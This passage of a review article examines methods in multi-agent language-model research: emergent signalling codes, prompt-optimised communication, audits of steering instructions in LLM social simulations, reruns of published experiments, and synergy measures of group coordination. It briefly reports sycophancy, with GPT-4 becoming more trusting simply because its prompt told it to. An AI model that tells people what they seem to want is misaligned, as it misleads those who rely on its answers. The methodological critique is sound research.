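| 125 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Spare messages still seem to help agents that have a notebook, but there is no clear trend for agents without one. Showing agents without a notebook more history didn't help. With 64 messages, they scored 0.52 whether they saw the last 20 rounds or the last 40, while agents with a notebook reached 0.94 seeing only the last ten rounds. These figures come from single runs of one model, so they are a reason to test memory designs separately but don't establish which one to use.

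### What the prompt left to discover

The sender's prompt in this experiment says "Develop consistent signal-to-object conventions." It also tells the sender to reuse the same code for the same object and to give different objects different codes. The receiver's prompt tells it to learn the sender's conventions and to prefer interpretations that fit past successes. Between them, these lines describe a perfect code in Lewis's game, so the experiment can't show that the agents came up with the idea of a consistent code. (The next section covers how to test the effect of such steering instructions.)

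The agents still had to settle which message went with which object without discussing it, stick to their choices and repair clashes. Despite the instruction about different codes, most senders used six or fewer messages for the eight objects, so some objects shared a message.

The senders also had to decide whether to give each feature its own symbol. Few did, and the prompt did not instruct them to, although object names such as "red_circle_small" already separated the features. The clearest case was a sender whose notebook listed A for red, C for blue, D for circle and E for square, and which added size only when necessary. Its partner never worked out the rule and kept a list of whole messages, but still got 88% right. A receiver can therefore memorise the messages of a compositional code without learning how they are built.

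### Letting another model rewrite the prompts

Agents can also keep a code in their instructions. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) paired GLM-5 as sender with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as receiver. Each agent had its own optimiser, in which a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, read that agent's scored rounds and proposed a new prompt. The optimiser kept the new prompt if it scored better on a set of test objects. The original prompts contained no code, but they told each agent to state the rule it was using and told the sender to keep its rule unless a past round contradicted it.

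In the first game, each object was a string of four letters from an alphabet of eight, which gives 4,096 possible objects. Each message was a string of twelve symbols from an alphabet of two. The receiver chose from eight candidates, and its only feedback was whether it was right. Both agents had access to their last 19 rounds, far too few to contain a message for every object.

Anand and colleagues tested the pair on 99 objects that it had never used. Guessing would score 12.5%, but they used a higher baseline of 58.9%, which a receiver could reach just by noticing repeated letters. If each letter always has the same symbols, the message for "kbb" contains a repeated block, so a receiver that knew nothing else about the code could rule out candidates without a repeated letter. The original prompts scored 33% without memory and 25% with it. The rewritten prompts scored 89% with memory and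 91% without it, so the code was in the prompts. It was written there in readable form, with a separate block of three symbols for each letter.

Claude wrote both prompts, so it might have chosen the same code twice without the agents needing to communicate. The evidence against this is a single run in which the agents had no memory of past rounds during the optimisation. The pair reached only 45%, because the receiver's new prompt was written to avoid assuming any particular code. A stronger test would use a different model for each agent's optimiser.

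The second game had 216 objects, each made of three letters from an alphabet of six, and messages of eight binary symbols. A code with a separate block for each letter would need nine symbols, which is one too many. A code can fit in eight by treating the object as a number in base 6 and writing that number in binary. For example, if k is 3, b is 5 and q is 4, then "kbq" is 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, or 10001110 in binary.

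At first the pair scored 11% at best, while random guessing among the 20 candidates would score 5%. The receiver could use the sender's rule, since it scored 97% when the researchers put the rule in its prompt, but it had too little evidence to work the rule out itself. About three successful rounds are usually enough to identify a rule of this type, and the receiver's memory held only about one on average. The sender also tended to use one message for several objects.

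Anand and colleagues therefore penalised the sender for reusing messages, made the receiver's memory discard failed rounds first, and optimised the sender before the receiver. The sender settled on a good rule in four of seven attempts. With a settled sender, only one of ten runs succeeded fully, scoring 88% on unseen objects, while the other nine averaged 14%. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Claude as the receiver's optimiser, all four runs succeeded. The players were the same in both cases, so finding this code depends at least partly on the optimiser.

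### Choosing symbols, memory, feedback and test objects

The symbols should mean as little as possible to the models. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that when models could signal to each other with numbers in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, they tended to repeat the numbers in the payoff table. In one-shot games, out of 39 different symbols, 1 and 0 made up 42% and 41% of the signals. Anand and colleagues avoided this problem by using scrambled letters and never using the same letters for objects and messages, so the sender couldn't spell out the target.

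Agents that can use ordinary language have little reason to invent a code. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), GPT-5 agents succeeded at a referential game in plain English without developing expressions specific to their partner. People shortened their descriptions by the second mention, but the agents hardly did. A strict limit on length can change this. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe pictures of flags. When limited to one word, it invented 46% of the words it used, such as "blorple", but with two words it invented almost none. When the prompt asked for a concise new language, pairs got 89% right with about ten characters, compared with 79% in ordinary language. This is good evidence that models can devise a shorter code, but not that they would do so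 unasked. Such messages can also be hard for outsiders to read.

A shared memory table is fine for an engineer who only needs the agents to coordinate, but a researcher testing whether agents can maintain a code themselves should give each one a private memory. Removing the memory at the end, as Anand and colleagues did, also helps show where the code is stored.

Feedback makes a large difference to how hard it is for the agents to invent a code. Talebirad and colleagues revealed the target after every round, so even a failure gave the receiver a correct example. Anand and colleagues revealed only success or failure, and their second game produced just 30 successes in 471 rounds before they changed the set-up. Before reporting that two models couldn't find a code, an experimenter should check how many usable examples the receiver had in its prompt.

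Testing agents on objects they haven't seen is the best way to tell whether their code follows a rule or is a memorised list. Talebirad and colleagues used all eight of their objects throughout, so their accuracy figures can't be used to tell which it was. With a larger set, an experimenter can hold some objects back and include candidates that differ from the target in a single feature. Agents whose code ignores that feature can't tell those candidates from the target. The same precautions apply to larger groups, such as the up to twenty agents that agreed on invented words for unfamiliar images in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026).

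## Checking whether the prompt produced the result

Many published prompts, like the one that told Talebirad and colleagues' agents to keep a consistent code, ask for part of the behaviour that the experiment reports. *The PIMMUR Principles*, in its version of September 2026, reports an audit of 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The auditors judged each study by six criteria, whose initials make up the name:

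| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, personality or role | Copies of one model that differ only in name | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | A model reads a made-up tally of other agents' answers | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry something over from earlier rounds | Each agent rephrases one message and never acts again | 83.5% |
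| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't ask for the behaviour under study | "You should demonstrate" confirmation bias | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell what the experiment is testing | A prompt sets out a famous game with its usual payoffs | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researchers compare the outcome with data on real people | They compare it only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

These shares exclude studies with too little published information to judge, so the true shares are probably lower. Only 14 studies met all six criteria, and 91.1% failed at least one (the paper describes this figure as a share of papers in one place and of studies in another).

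That doesn't mean 91.1% of the results are wrong. A one-shot game fails on memory because each agent acts only once, and a study that never mentions people can fail on realism. The auditors say their criteria don't apply to research on how groups of machines behave, but their inclusion rules didn't require a study to make a claim about people. Minimal control and unawareness matter more widely because they affect any claim about what models do unprompted. Most studies failed each one.

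### How the auditors measured recognition and steering

To test for experiment recognition, the auditors gave six recent models the instructions from each study. They then told the models to forget those instructions, work out what the user was trying to find out, and name the social phenomenon. An answer counted as correct if it named the phenomenon and explained how it works. The overall success rate was 65.2%, but it varied widely by subject. The rate was about 95% for bargaining games such as the dictator game, 84% for studies of conformity, 54% for negotiations and 8% for simulations of crowd movement.

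The rate was 50.8% in an earlier pilot with older models, including GPT-4o. The auditors conclude that the problem gets worse as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the rise may come from the choice of studies. The question is also leading, because it asks whether the instructions replicate a social experiment. Like Barrie and Törnberg's questions about the naming game, it can't show whether recognition affects how the models play.

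The auditors looked for steering instructions by showing the same six models each study's prompts and the result the study was meant to produce. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of the prompts as steering. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%, so the figure depends a good deal on which model judges.

The auditors also compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

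κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The mean kappa was 0.49, ranging from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. If two judges each flag half the prompts, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 means about 75% agreement. The models often flagged personality traits, which the human judges accepted as ordinary background. A model is therefore useful for finding suspect lines, but a person should decide which ones count.

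The auditors' rule is a good guide for that decision. A line in the prompt is steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported result would probably disappear. "Answer with one letter" is not steering, because the harness needs it. Whether a result would disappear is a guess until someone runs the experiment without the line.

### Five experiments run again

The auditors did this for five published experiments. They chose experiments that had released their code, made claims about human behaviour and failed on minimal control or unawareness, so the results don't show how many of the other studies would change. The models were also old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B.

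| Experiment | What the auditors changed | Original design | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed the line asking for confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believed the story | 32.8% |
| Telephone game | Removed "as accurately as possible" | Messages drifted slowly | Messages drifted faster |
| Social balance | Added personalities, replaced stated relationships with conversation, and asked open questions | 60.7% of groups balanced | 34.4% |
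| Herd effect | Replaced a list of others' answers with conversation | More switching to the others' answer | Less switching |
| Network growth | Added personalities and conversation, and hid how many friends each agent had | A few agents with very many friends | The same pattern |

The fake news experiment discussed earlier is the easiest to interpret. The auditors changed only one line of the prompt, about confirmation bias, so the drop of 23 points can safely be attributed to that line. Thirty agents, two of which started with a false story, talked to each other for 20 rounds. With the line in the prompt, agents repeated the line word for word in their reasoning and accepted the story. Without it, they often asked for independent verification. When the story was a scientific falsehood, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, all the agents disbelieved it within five rounds in nearly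 every simulation.

In the telephone game, 15 agents pass a message along a chain. The original study examined how messages become distorted, but its prompt told agents to be as accurate as possible. When the auditors removed that instruction, distortion increased, which shows that a steering instruction can hide an effect as well as create one. The auditors' paper is therefore wrong to list message decay among the phenomena that vanish or reverse under its criteria.

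The social balance experiment tested a theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider, later extended by James Davis. In this theory, three people form a balanced group if they are all friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all three are enemies. In the original experiment, each agent read who liked whom and had to say whether its new opinion of another agent would be "negative or positive". In the new version, agents with different personalities talked to each other and described their opinions in their own words. Software then scored the descriptions as positive or negative.

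The auditors conclude that the original agents were acting out a theory they had recognised. Some direct evidence supports this, as agents in the original design mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning. The auditors also introduced the changes separately. Interaction alone made almost no difference, varied personalities lowered the balanced share by 14 points, and the changes meant to prevent recognition lowered it by 26 points, about the whole gap.

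However, those last changes also removed the information about who disliked whom, and an agent that doesn't know two of its friends are enemies has no reason to drop either of them. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because some agents remarked that two of their friends were enemies and stayed friends with both. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could state all the relationships in ordinary sentences, ask an open question, and check that models no longer recognise the theory.

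The herd experiment has a similar problem. GPT-4o mini answered 2,152 multiple-choice questions and could then change its answer. In the original design, it first read a list of what other agents thought. In the new one, it talked to agents whose prompts told them to favour a particular answer, and had to infer their views from the conversation. The odds of switching differed by a factor of 1.54, roughly the difference between switching 40% and 30% of the time. The model may have conformed less in the new design because it no longer recognised a conformity experiment, or because a conversation gave it a vaguer idea of the majority's view than a list did.

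In the network experiment, 300 agents joined one at a time and each chose existing members to befriend. The original prompt gave the number of friends each member already had, while the new design hid these numbers. Both produced a power law, in which the number of agents with k friends falls roughly as k^(−α). The exponent α was 1.90 in the original design and 2.13 in the new one, so in both cases doubling k cuts the number of agents to about a quarter. The original explanation was that newcomers prefer members who already have many friends. That may not be right, because the power law also appeared when newcomers couldn't see the numbers. Perhaps they all liked the same few friendly personalities. The evidence that the two patterns match is also weak, because the 95% interval for the difference between the exponents runs from −0.37 to 0.84.

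To avoid these ambiguities, *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating a simulation into its environment, agents, engine (which decides who acts when) and evaluation measures. For each hypothesis, the researcher writes down the one component that will change, the ones that will stay fixed, and the measurement that would count as evidence. The fake news and telephone experiments meet this standard, but the other three don't.

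### Removing the line, then reversing it

An experimenter who suspects that a line in the prompt produced the result should run the experiment first without that line and then with its opposite. In the fake news experiment, the auditors' reversed prompt told agents to favour information that contradicted their existing beliefs. With neither instruction, the results were closer to those from the reversed prompt than to those from the original, which suggests that these agents were fairly sceptical by default and that the original line made them less so.

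Reversing a line is most informative when removing it changes nothing. If the reversed line changes the result, the model can follow such instructions, and the original line probably described what it already did. If the reversed line changes nothing either, the model may be ignoring both versions, or something else in the prompt may determine the result. In the telephone game, the auditors found no significant difference between agents with no instruction and agents told to play "as inaccurately as possible" (P = 0.079). They infer that the model distorts messages by default, but a P value so close to the usual 0.05 threshold is poor evidence that the two conditions are the same.

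### Rewording everything else

Removing a line also makes the prompt shorter and changes its wording, and either could affect the result. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such effects can be. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a strategic persona that wanted to maximise its payoff. They cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written as a paragraph of plain prose, but in only 23.0% when it was written as a descriptive bullet list with matched content.

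The largest gap between any two of the three formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. One model passing this test is therefore little evidence that another would. The same change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against scripted opponents, compared with 75 when two models played each other, perhaps because two models that can both respond to a defection reduce each other's cooperation.

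Most rewordings have much smaller effects. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small open-weight models in five kinds of game. Presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the content, such as a selfish persona, did so in 56 of 111. But a few of the presentation changes had very large effects. For example, listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points.

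The best check is to write several versions of the whole prompt and run each with and without the suspect line. If removing the line lowers belief by about 20 points in every version, the line is responsible. If the effect appears in only one version, the wording matters at least as much. The auditors ran a small version of this check on the fake news experiment. When they rephrased the prompts, the gap fell from 23.3 points to 16.1.

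Features that every agent shares need the same treatment. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, a shared list of names hid some negotiation between agents. Every agent saw the ten names in the same order, and the harness counted unreadable replies as votes for the first name. Six models agreed on a name within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement, so it looked as if they had memorised the outcome rather than negotiated it. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the five of these models with full records still agreed, but took 75 to 129 interactions.

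### Asking the model what is being tested

Asking a model whether it recognises an experiment takes little effort, and should be done in a separate conversation so that the question can't affect play. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of agents in asset markets, researchers asked each model directly about the experiment, five times per question. They also searched the reasons the agents gave during play for words that might suggest recognition, such as the names of economists who had run the original experiments. OpenAI's o3 used the word "laboratory" 311 times in 1,800 explanations, but when the researchers read them, they found that it was mostly discussing how to maximise its earnings and was not trying to copy human behaviour. A keyword search can therefore only show which transcripts someone should read.

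Recognising an experiment doesn't always influence a model's behaviour. In Bin Tareaf's tests, whether a model could name the game didn't predict how it played. One way to check for an influence is to name the experiment in the prompt and see what changes. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which covers seven classic psychology experiments, reports that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In those cases, the model's knowledge of the experiment evidently didn't affect its behaviour until the prompt named it. If naming the experiment makes no difference, either the model had already recognised it or recognition doesn't matter, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

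Disguising the experiment may help. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* used colour labels for this reason, although the payoffs can still reveal which experiment it is. A more thorough remedy, which the PIMMUR auditors suggest but didn't try, is to use a model trained only on old texts. For example, the training data of Talkie-13B, a "vintage" model, stops at 1930, so it shouldn't include later psychology experiments.

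### Changing the payoffs

A model can recognise a game and still use its payoffs to choose an answer. An experimenter can test whether the model relies on recognition or on the payoffs by changing the payoffs so that the well-known answer is wrong.

Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, so a responder who cares only about points should accept anything above zero, though people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so the best strategy is to reject offers below 40 and accept those above it.

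Offers between about 30 and 40 can show whether a model is copying a human habit or responding to the new payoffs. For example, a model copying the habit would accept an offer of 37, while one responding to the payoffs would reject it. An offer of 20 can't separate the two explanations, because both predict rejection. When the models also made the offers, seven of the nine never faced one between 30 and 40. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, and looked for the threshold at which it switched from rejecting to accepting.

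| What happened to the threshold when rejection paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| It moved to where the payoffs required | 1 |
| It moved part of the way | 2 |
| It moved the wrong way | 2 |
| It didn't move | 3 |
| It appeared for the first time, at about the human level | 1 |
| The model had no threshold | 3 |

R1-Distill was the only model that succeeded and the only one trained to reason. It rejected offers of up to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of a memorised answer. It rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although it could have had 40. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10.

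The overall rejection rate alone would be misleading for several of these models. A model that rejected every offer would make the right choice for six of the nine, and could be mistaken for one that had understood the new payoffs. Failure is not always a sign of memorisation either. Qwen3-8B may not have understood the rule about rejection, so it makes sense to test the model on the payoffs first, as Fontana and colleagues did.

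The altered prisoner's dilemma rewards cooperation whatever the other player does. In the notation used earlier, this requires R > T and S > P. Players of the ordinary game are well known to defect often in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. In the altered game, defecting then would only lose them points. Yet Qwen3-32B, which never defected in the first nine rounds, defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models with usable results showed this last-round effect, which is good evidence that these three models were following a remembered pattern, at least in that round. However, all twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the success of the one reasoning model suggests that larger current models might do better.

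### A drawing experiment

Olivier Auber's *The F\*cking PROMPT* describes an experiment that shows why the first check matters. Nine agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash each controlled a 20-by-20-pixel square of a shared canvas. They could see the whole canvas and their neighbours' squares. Under about 20 earlier prompts, they had produced separate fragments with sharp boundaries.

The prompt that worked told each agent to estimate how many words it would need to describe the situation. If the estimate was more than 50, the agent was to write "too complex" and copy its neighbours' colours and shapes, extend their patterns, blur the edges and join the dominant trend. Over about 100 rounds, the boundaries softened and the squares merged into a common scene. Auber describes the result as "collective patterns nobody programmed".

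Nearly all of this follows from the prompt's instructions. An agent that copies its neighbours and blurs its edges will produce a picture with few boundaries, so the convergence isn't emergent in the sense used here. The subject the agents converged on may be emergent. Auber's description of the prompt doesn't mention the green landscape with two coloured pillars that appears in the log, so the agents must have arrived at it between them.

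Auber says that people cooperate because they are overwhelmed, and that language models needed an artificial limit to do the same. The experiment can't test this, because the prompt introduced the limit and the instruction to copy together. To separate their effects, he could keep the 50-word limit and remove the list of things to copy, or tell overwhelmed agents to make their squares more distinctive. One entry in the published log fits his explanation poorly. In round 98, an agent called the canvas "too complex" but planned to reinforce the "unique identity" of its own figure.

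Auber also argues that a prompt is more than a set of instructions because it forms the "cognitive architecture" in which a model works. On this view, he was designing a group of agents that could draw together, and telling them to copy was part of the design. This is a good defence if the aim is engineering, but the claim should then be that this prompt makes agents blend their drawings. Testing that claim requires repeated runs and a measure of how well they blend. Auber lists measurement and tests on other models as future work.

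### Can simulations tell us about people?

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue for using models in place of human subjects. Simulated subjects are cheap, and researchers can use them to try out a policy or explore historical counterfactuals that no real experiment could test. Some simulations have predicted human responses well. In a study by Hewitt and colleagues covering 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with 1,052 people, and the agents predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

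Hewitt and colleagues' study is also unusual in guarding against data leakage by comparing models with people on new scenarios. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies in which no other study did this.

Anthis and colleagues recommend the method for now for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm. They don't claim that it is ready for general use, and they name five problems that researchers need to solve. One is sycophancy, the tendency to give users what they seem to want. For example, GPT-4 became more trusting in an experiment when its prompt said "you need to trust the other player", while people didn't respond to such a simple instruction. Such an instruction may therefore distort a simulation more than it would distort the human experiment.

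The best cited results mostly concern how individuals answer questions. Interaction seems to be harder. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of eleven models made first-round contributions close to the human average of about half the available points. People typically reduce their contributions to about 15% by the tenth round. None of the models ended close to that figure, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start.

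Too little variety among the agents is one likely reason. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that models behave like an "average persona". When GPT-4 played the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, it favoured the same numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose the less popular numbers much less often than people did. This lack of variety matters if the outcome depends on unusual people, such as the few who start a riot or refuse to join one. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much their agents vary, and make only broad claims about the group when the agents vary less than people do.

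*Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) describes a deeper problem, which also helps to explain why steering instructions are so common. Its example is a standard model of how new products spread, in which a person adopts the product either with a fixed probability, because of advertising, or with a probability that rises with the share of friends who already have it. If language models talked the decision over instead, their conversations would wander, so the modeller would be tempted to tell them to adopt once enough friends had done so. The conversations would then be pointless, because a few lines of ordinary code could do the same job. The paper concludes that language models suit studies in which the wording of conversations matters, and are a poor choice for explaining how group patterns arise.

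This seems too pessimistic as a general rule. The naming-game populations produced a pattern that their prompt did not specify, and researchers could trace it to how agents reacted to failed matches. But the dilemma does apply to any simulation that produces the expected result only after a few extra instructions.

A reasonable compromise is to require more checks when more depends on the answer. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, would require few checks for a study that only generates hypotheses, more for one that explains why something happens, and the most for one that recommends a policy. In reply to the objection that every method is sensitive to its set-up, including experiments with people, they say that other fields have developed standard ways to check for this and that simulation with language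 models needs its own. They suggest that small laboratories that can't afford full audits test the choices most likely to affect their particular claim and list the ones they left untested.

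## Measuring whether agents coordinate as a group

When ten agents share a task, they may be coordinating, or each may be following its own habits while the harness combines the results. Success rates often can't distinguish the two. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether the group's next behaviour can be predicted better from the agents together than from each agent separately.

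### A game in which identical agents fail

Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and they win if the guesses add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents can't see each other's guesses or send messages, and they don't know how many agents are playing.

On the project's website, Riedl (2026) gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. The total is too low if everyone guesses 5 (50) and too high if everyone guesses 6 (60). Agents that all reason alike will swing between these two guesses, but the group would win if five agents guessed 5 and the other five guessed 6.

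Riedl compared three prompts:

| Condition | Contents of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain | The rules, the agent's own past guesses with the feedback, and advice to start with binary search (guessing the midpoint of the range that remains) |
| Persona | The same, plus a paragraph describing a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music |
| Theory of mind | The persona, plus an instruction to think about what others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group" |

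The theory-of-mind prompt extends the perspective-taking prompts for single models to a group. It also steers agents towards complementary behaviour, which is what the experiment looks for. The plain prompt steers them away from it by telling every agent to "Always start with" the same strategy. This makes swinging back and forth more likely, so the plain groups don't show how the models would play without advice.

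### Information that only a group has

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit.

Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match (a rule called exclusive-or). Someone who sees only one coin still has a 50% chance of guessing the outcome, so each coin alone gives 0 bits about it. Both coins together determine the outcome, so they give 1 bit. This bit is an example of synergy, which is information that several agents' states give jointly but no single one gives alone.

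Now suppose that both agents copy the outcome from the same screen. Each gives 1 bit about it, and the two together still give only 1 bit, because they give the same one. This information is redundant. Partial information decomposition, a method introduced by Williams and Beer in 2010, divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

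In the exclusive-or case the parts are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and in the copying case they are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

### Subtracting the parts from the whole

With ten agents, a full decomposition has far too many parts to calculate. Riedl therefore begins with a simpler score, which subtracts what the agents reveal one at a time from what the group's state reveals:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

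Here V_t is the group's error in round t (its total minus the target), and X_{k,t} is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. The first term measures how well the group's error predicts its error in the next round. The sum adds up how well each agent's guess predicts that next error. A positive score indicates that the group's error contains predictive information that the agents' guesses don't provide separately.

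A negative score is harder to interpret. For example, three agents might all hold the same bit, which never changes, with the group's state defined as that bit. The group's state then gives 1 bit of information about the group's future, enough to predict it perfectly, and so does each agent's bit. The score is 1 − 3 = −2, although the agents are perfectly aligned, because the formula subtracts the shared bit three times.

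Copying can also hide real synergy. Suppose each of the three agents also has a private bit. These private bits change from round to round, but their parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) stays the same. If the group's state consists of the shared bit and this parity, the group predicts 2 bits of its own future. Each agent still predicts only 1, since its private bit reveals nothing about the other two. The score is 2 − 3 = −1, so it does not detect the full bit of synergy that is present.

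Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, propose adding back the shared information that the formula subtracts more than once. Their simplest correction adds (n − 1) times the information that all n agents share. For three agents sharing 1 bit, this adds 2 bits, which raises the score from −2 to 0 in the pure copying case and from −1 to 1 in the mixed case. The error grows with the size of the group, and without the correction ten copies of one bit would score −9. Further corrections deal with information shared by smaller subgroups.

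Riedl adds two tests that don't rely on this subtraction. The first measures synergy, which is the information about two agents' next guesses that comes only from considering their current guesses together, and takes the median over all 45 pairs. The second compares how much three agents' guesses jointly reveal about the group's next error with how much the most informative pair among them reveals, and takes the median over all 120 trios.

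### Two ways to shuffle the data

Even random guesses produce positive mutual information in a short game, because a few rounds contain accidental patterns. If two unrelated quantities each take two values, their measured mutual information over ten rounds averages roughly 0.08 bits. The whole-minus-parts score subtracts ten such terms, so noise would score about −0.7. Riedl therefore compares each game with shuffled versions of itself.

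One method shuffles the guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps the group's total the same, but a high guess may now belong to an agent that usually guesses low. If the real game scores higher than its shuffled versions, the score depends on which agent made each guess, not only on the group's totals.

The other method shuffles the data over time. If the real game scores higher than the shuffled data, the order of the rounds matters, so the result isn't just due to the overall mix of guesses or the small number of rounds. The paper describes this shuffle inconsistently. In the main text, the shuffle preserves each agent's own pattern over time but breaks the alignment between agents, while in the appendix, it reorders blocks of rounds for all agents together, which leaves their guesses within each round aligned. Only the version in the main text would isolate coordination between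 agents.

Neither shuffle rules out the possibility that the agents are only reacting to the same feedback. Ten agents that all lower their guesses after "too high" and raise them after "too low" produce a predictable sequence even if they ignore one another. Riedl therefore also simulated agents that mechanically follow binary search, and subtracted their behaviour from the real data.

### Results of the main experiment

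Riedl ran 600 games with GPT-4.1, 200 in each condition. The p-values below come from tests of whether each quantity was above zero after correcting for time trends and for the scores of shuffled games.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole minus parts | Positive (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | Positive (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | Positive (p = 0.02) |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
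| What three agents reveal about the next error | Nothing detectable (p = 0.974) | Nothing detectable (p = 0.846) | Positive (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| What three agents reveal beyond the best pair | Slightly positive (p = 0.026) | About zero | About zero |

Only the theory-of-mind groups showed joint predictive information about the group's outcome. Riedl concludes that the instruction turned a loose collection of agents into an integrated group. But joint information includes whatever the agents reveal separately or in common, so it doesn't by itself show synergy. In the theory-of-mind groups, three agents revealed no more than the best pair, and Riedl describes their collective state as stable but redundant. The two measures in the table that test for synergy directly gave the weakest evidence of it in these groups.

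On the project's website, Riedl writes that synergy between pairs was significantly elevated in the theory-of-mind condition, but the paper's appendix reports the fewest significant groups for that condition.

The ranking of the conditions also depends on how the data are prepared. The main analysis reduces every guess to "high" or "low". When Riedl used three levels and removed a straight-line time trend, synergy between pairs was significant in the plain and persona groups but not in the theory-of-mind groups (p = 0.991). When he subtracted the simulated binary-search agents instead, it was significant only in the theory-of-mind groups (p = 0.025). He considers this comparison stricter because it removes the common reaction to feedback, which is a good reason to prefer it. However, the result reverses with the choice of baseline, so it needs confirmation from another experiment.

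Small samples are the most likely cause of this instability. Two agents with two levels each have 4 possible joint states, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible transitions from one round to the next. With three levels there are 81. Ten rounds contain only nine transitions. The corrected whole-minus-parts scores also show the effect of small samples. If the group's error takes only two values, no uncorrected score can exceed 1 bit, yet one corrected score was 4.9, which is possible only if the shuffled versions of that game scored far below zero.

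Riedl also tested whether agents differed consistently from one another, either in how high they guessed or in how their guesses changed over time. More groups showed such differences with personas than without, and more still with the theory-of-mind instruction. Which of the 20 characters a group contained made no detectable difference. Consistent differences between agents don't establish coordination on their own, because ten agents with different fixed habits would pass this test even if they ignored the feedback.

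### Did coordination help the groups win?

Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. In a regression, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). This fits Riedl's view that a good team needs a common aim as well as complementary contributions.

He also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. The theory-of-mind instruction appeared to raise the chance of success by 3.4 percentage points through increased synergy, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 7 points. The p-value was 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. This is weak evidence for a benefit, and the instruction had no significant overall effect on success.

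This question is hard to study because successful games end early, which leaves less time for coordination to develop and less data for measuring it. Riedl therefore measured synergy over only the first ten rounds, and reweighted the data because about 23% of games had finished by then. This removes the most obvious bias, but he assigned prompts at random, not levels of synergy, so something else about a game could have raised both its synergy and its chance of success.

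### How 3.5% of runs can give a highly significant result

In the direct comparison with shuffled data, the whole-minus-parts score had a p-value below 0.05 in about 3.5% of the 600 games, less than the 5% or so expected by chance. Yet the combined p-value for all the games was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Riedl combined the p-values by Fisher's method, which calculates

−2 Σ ln p_i

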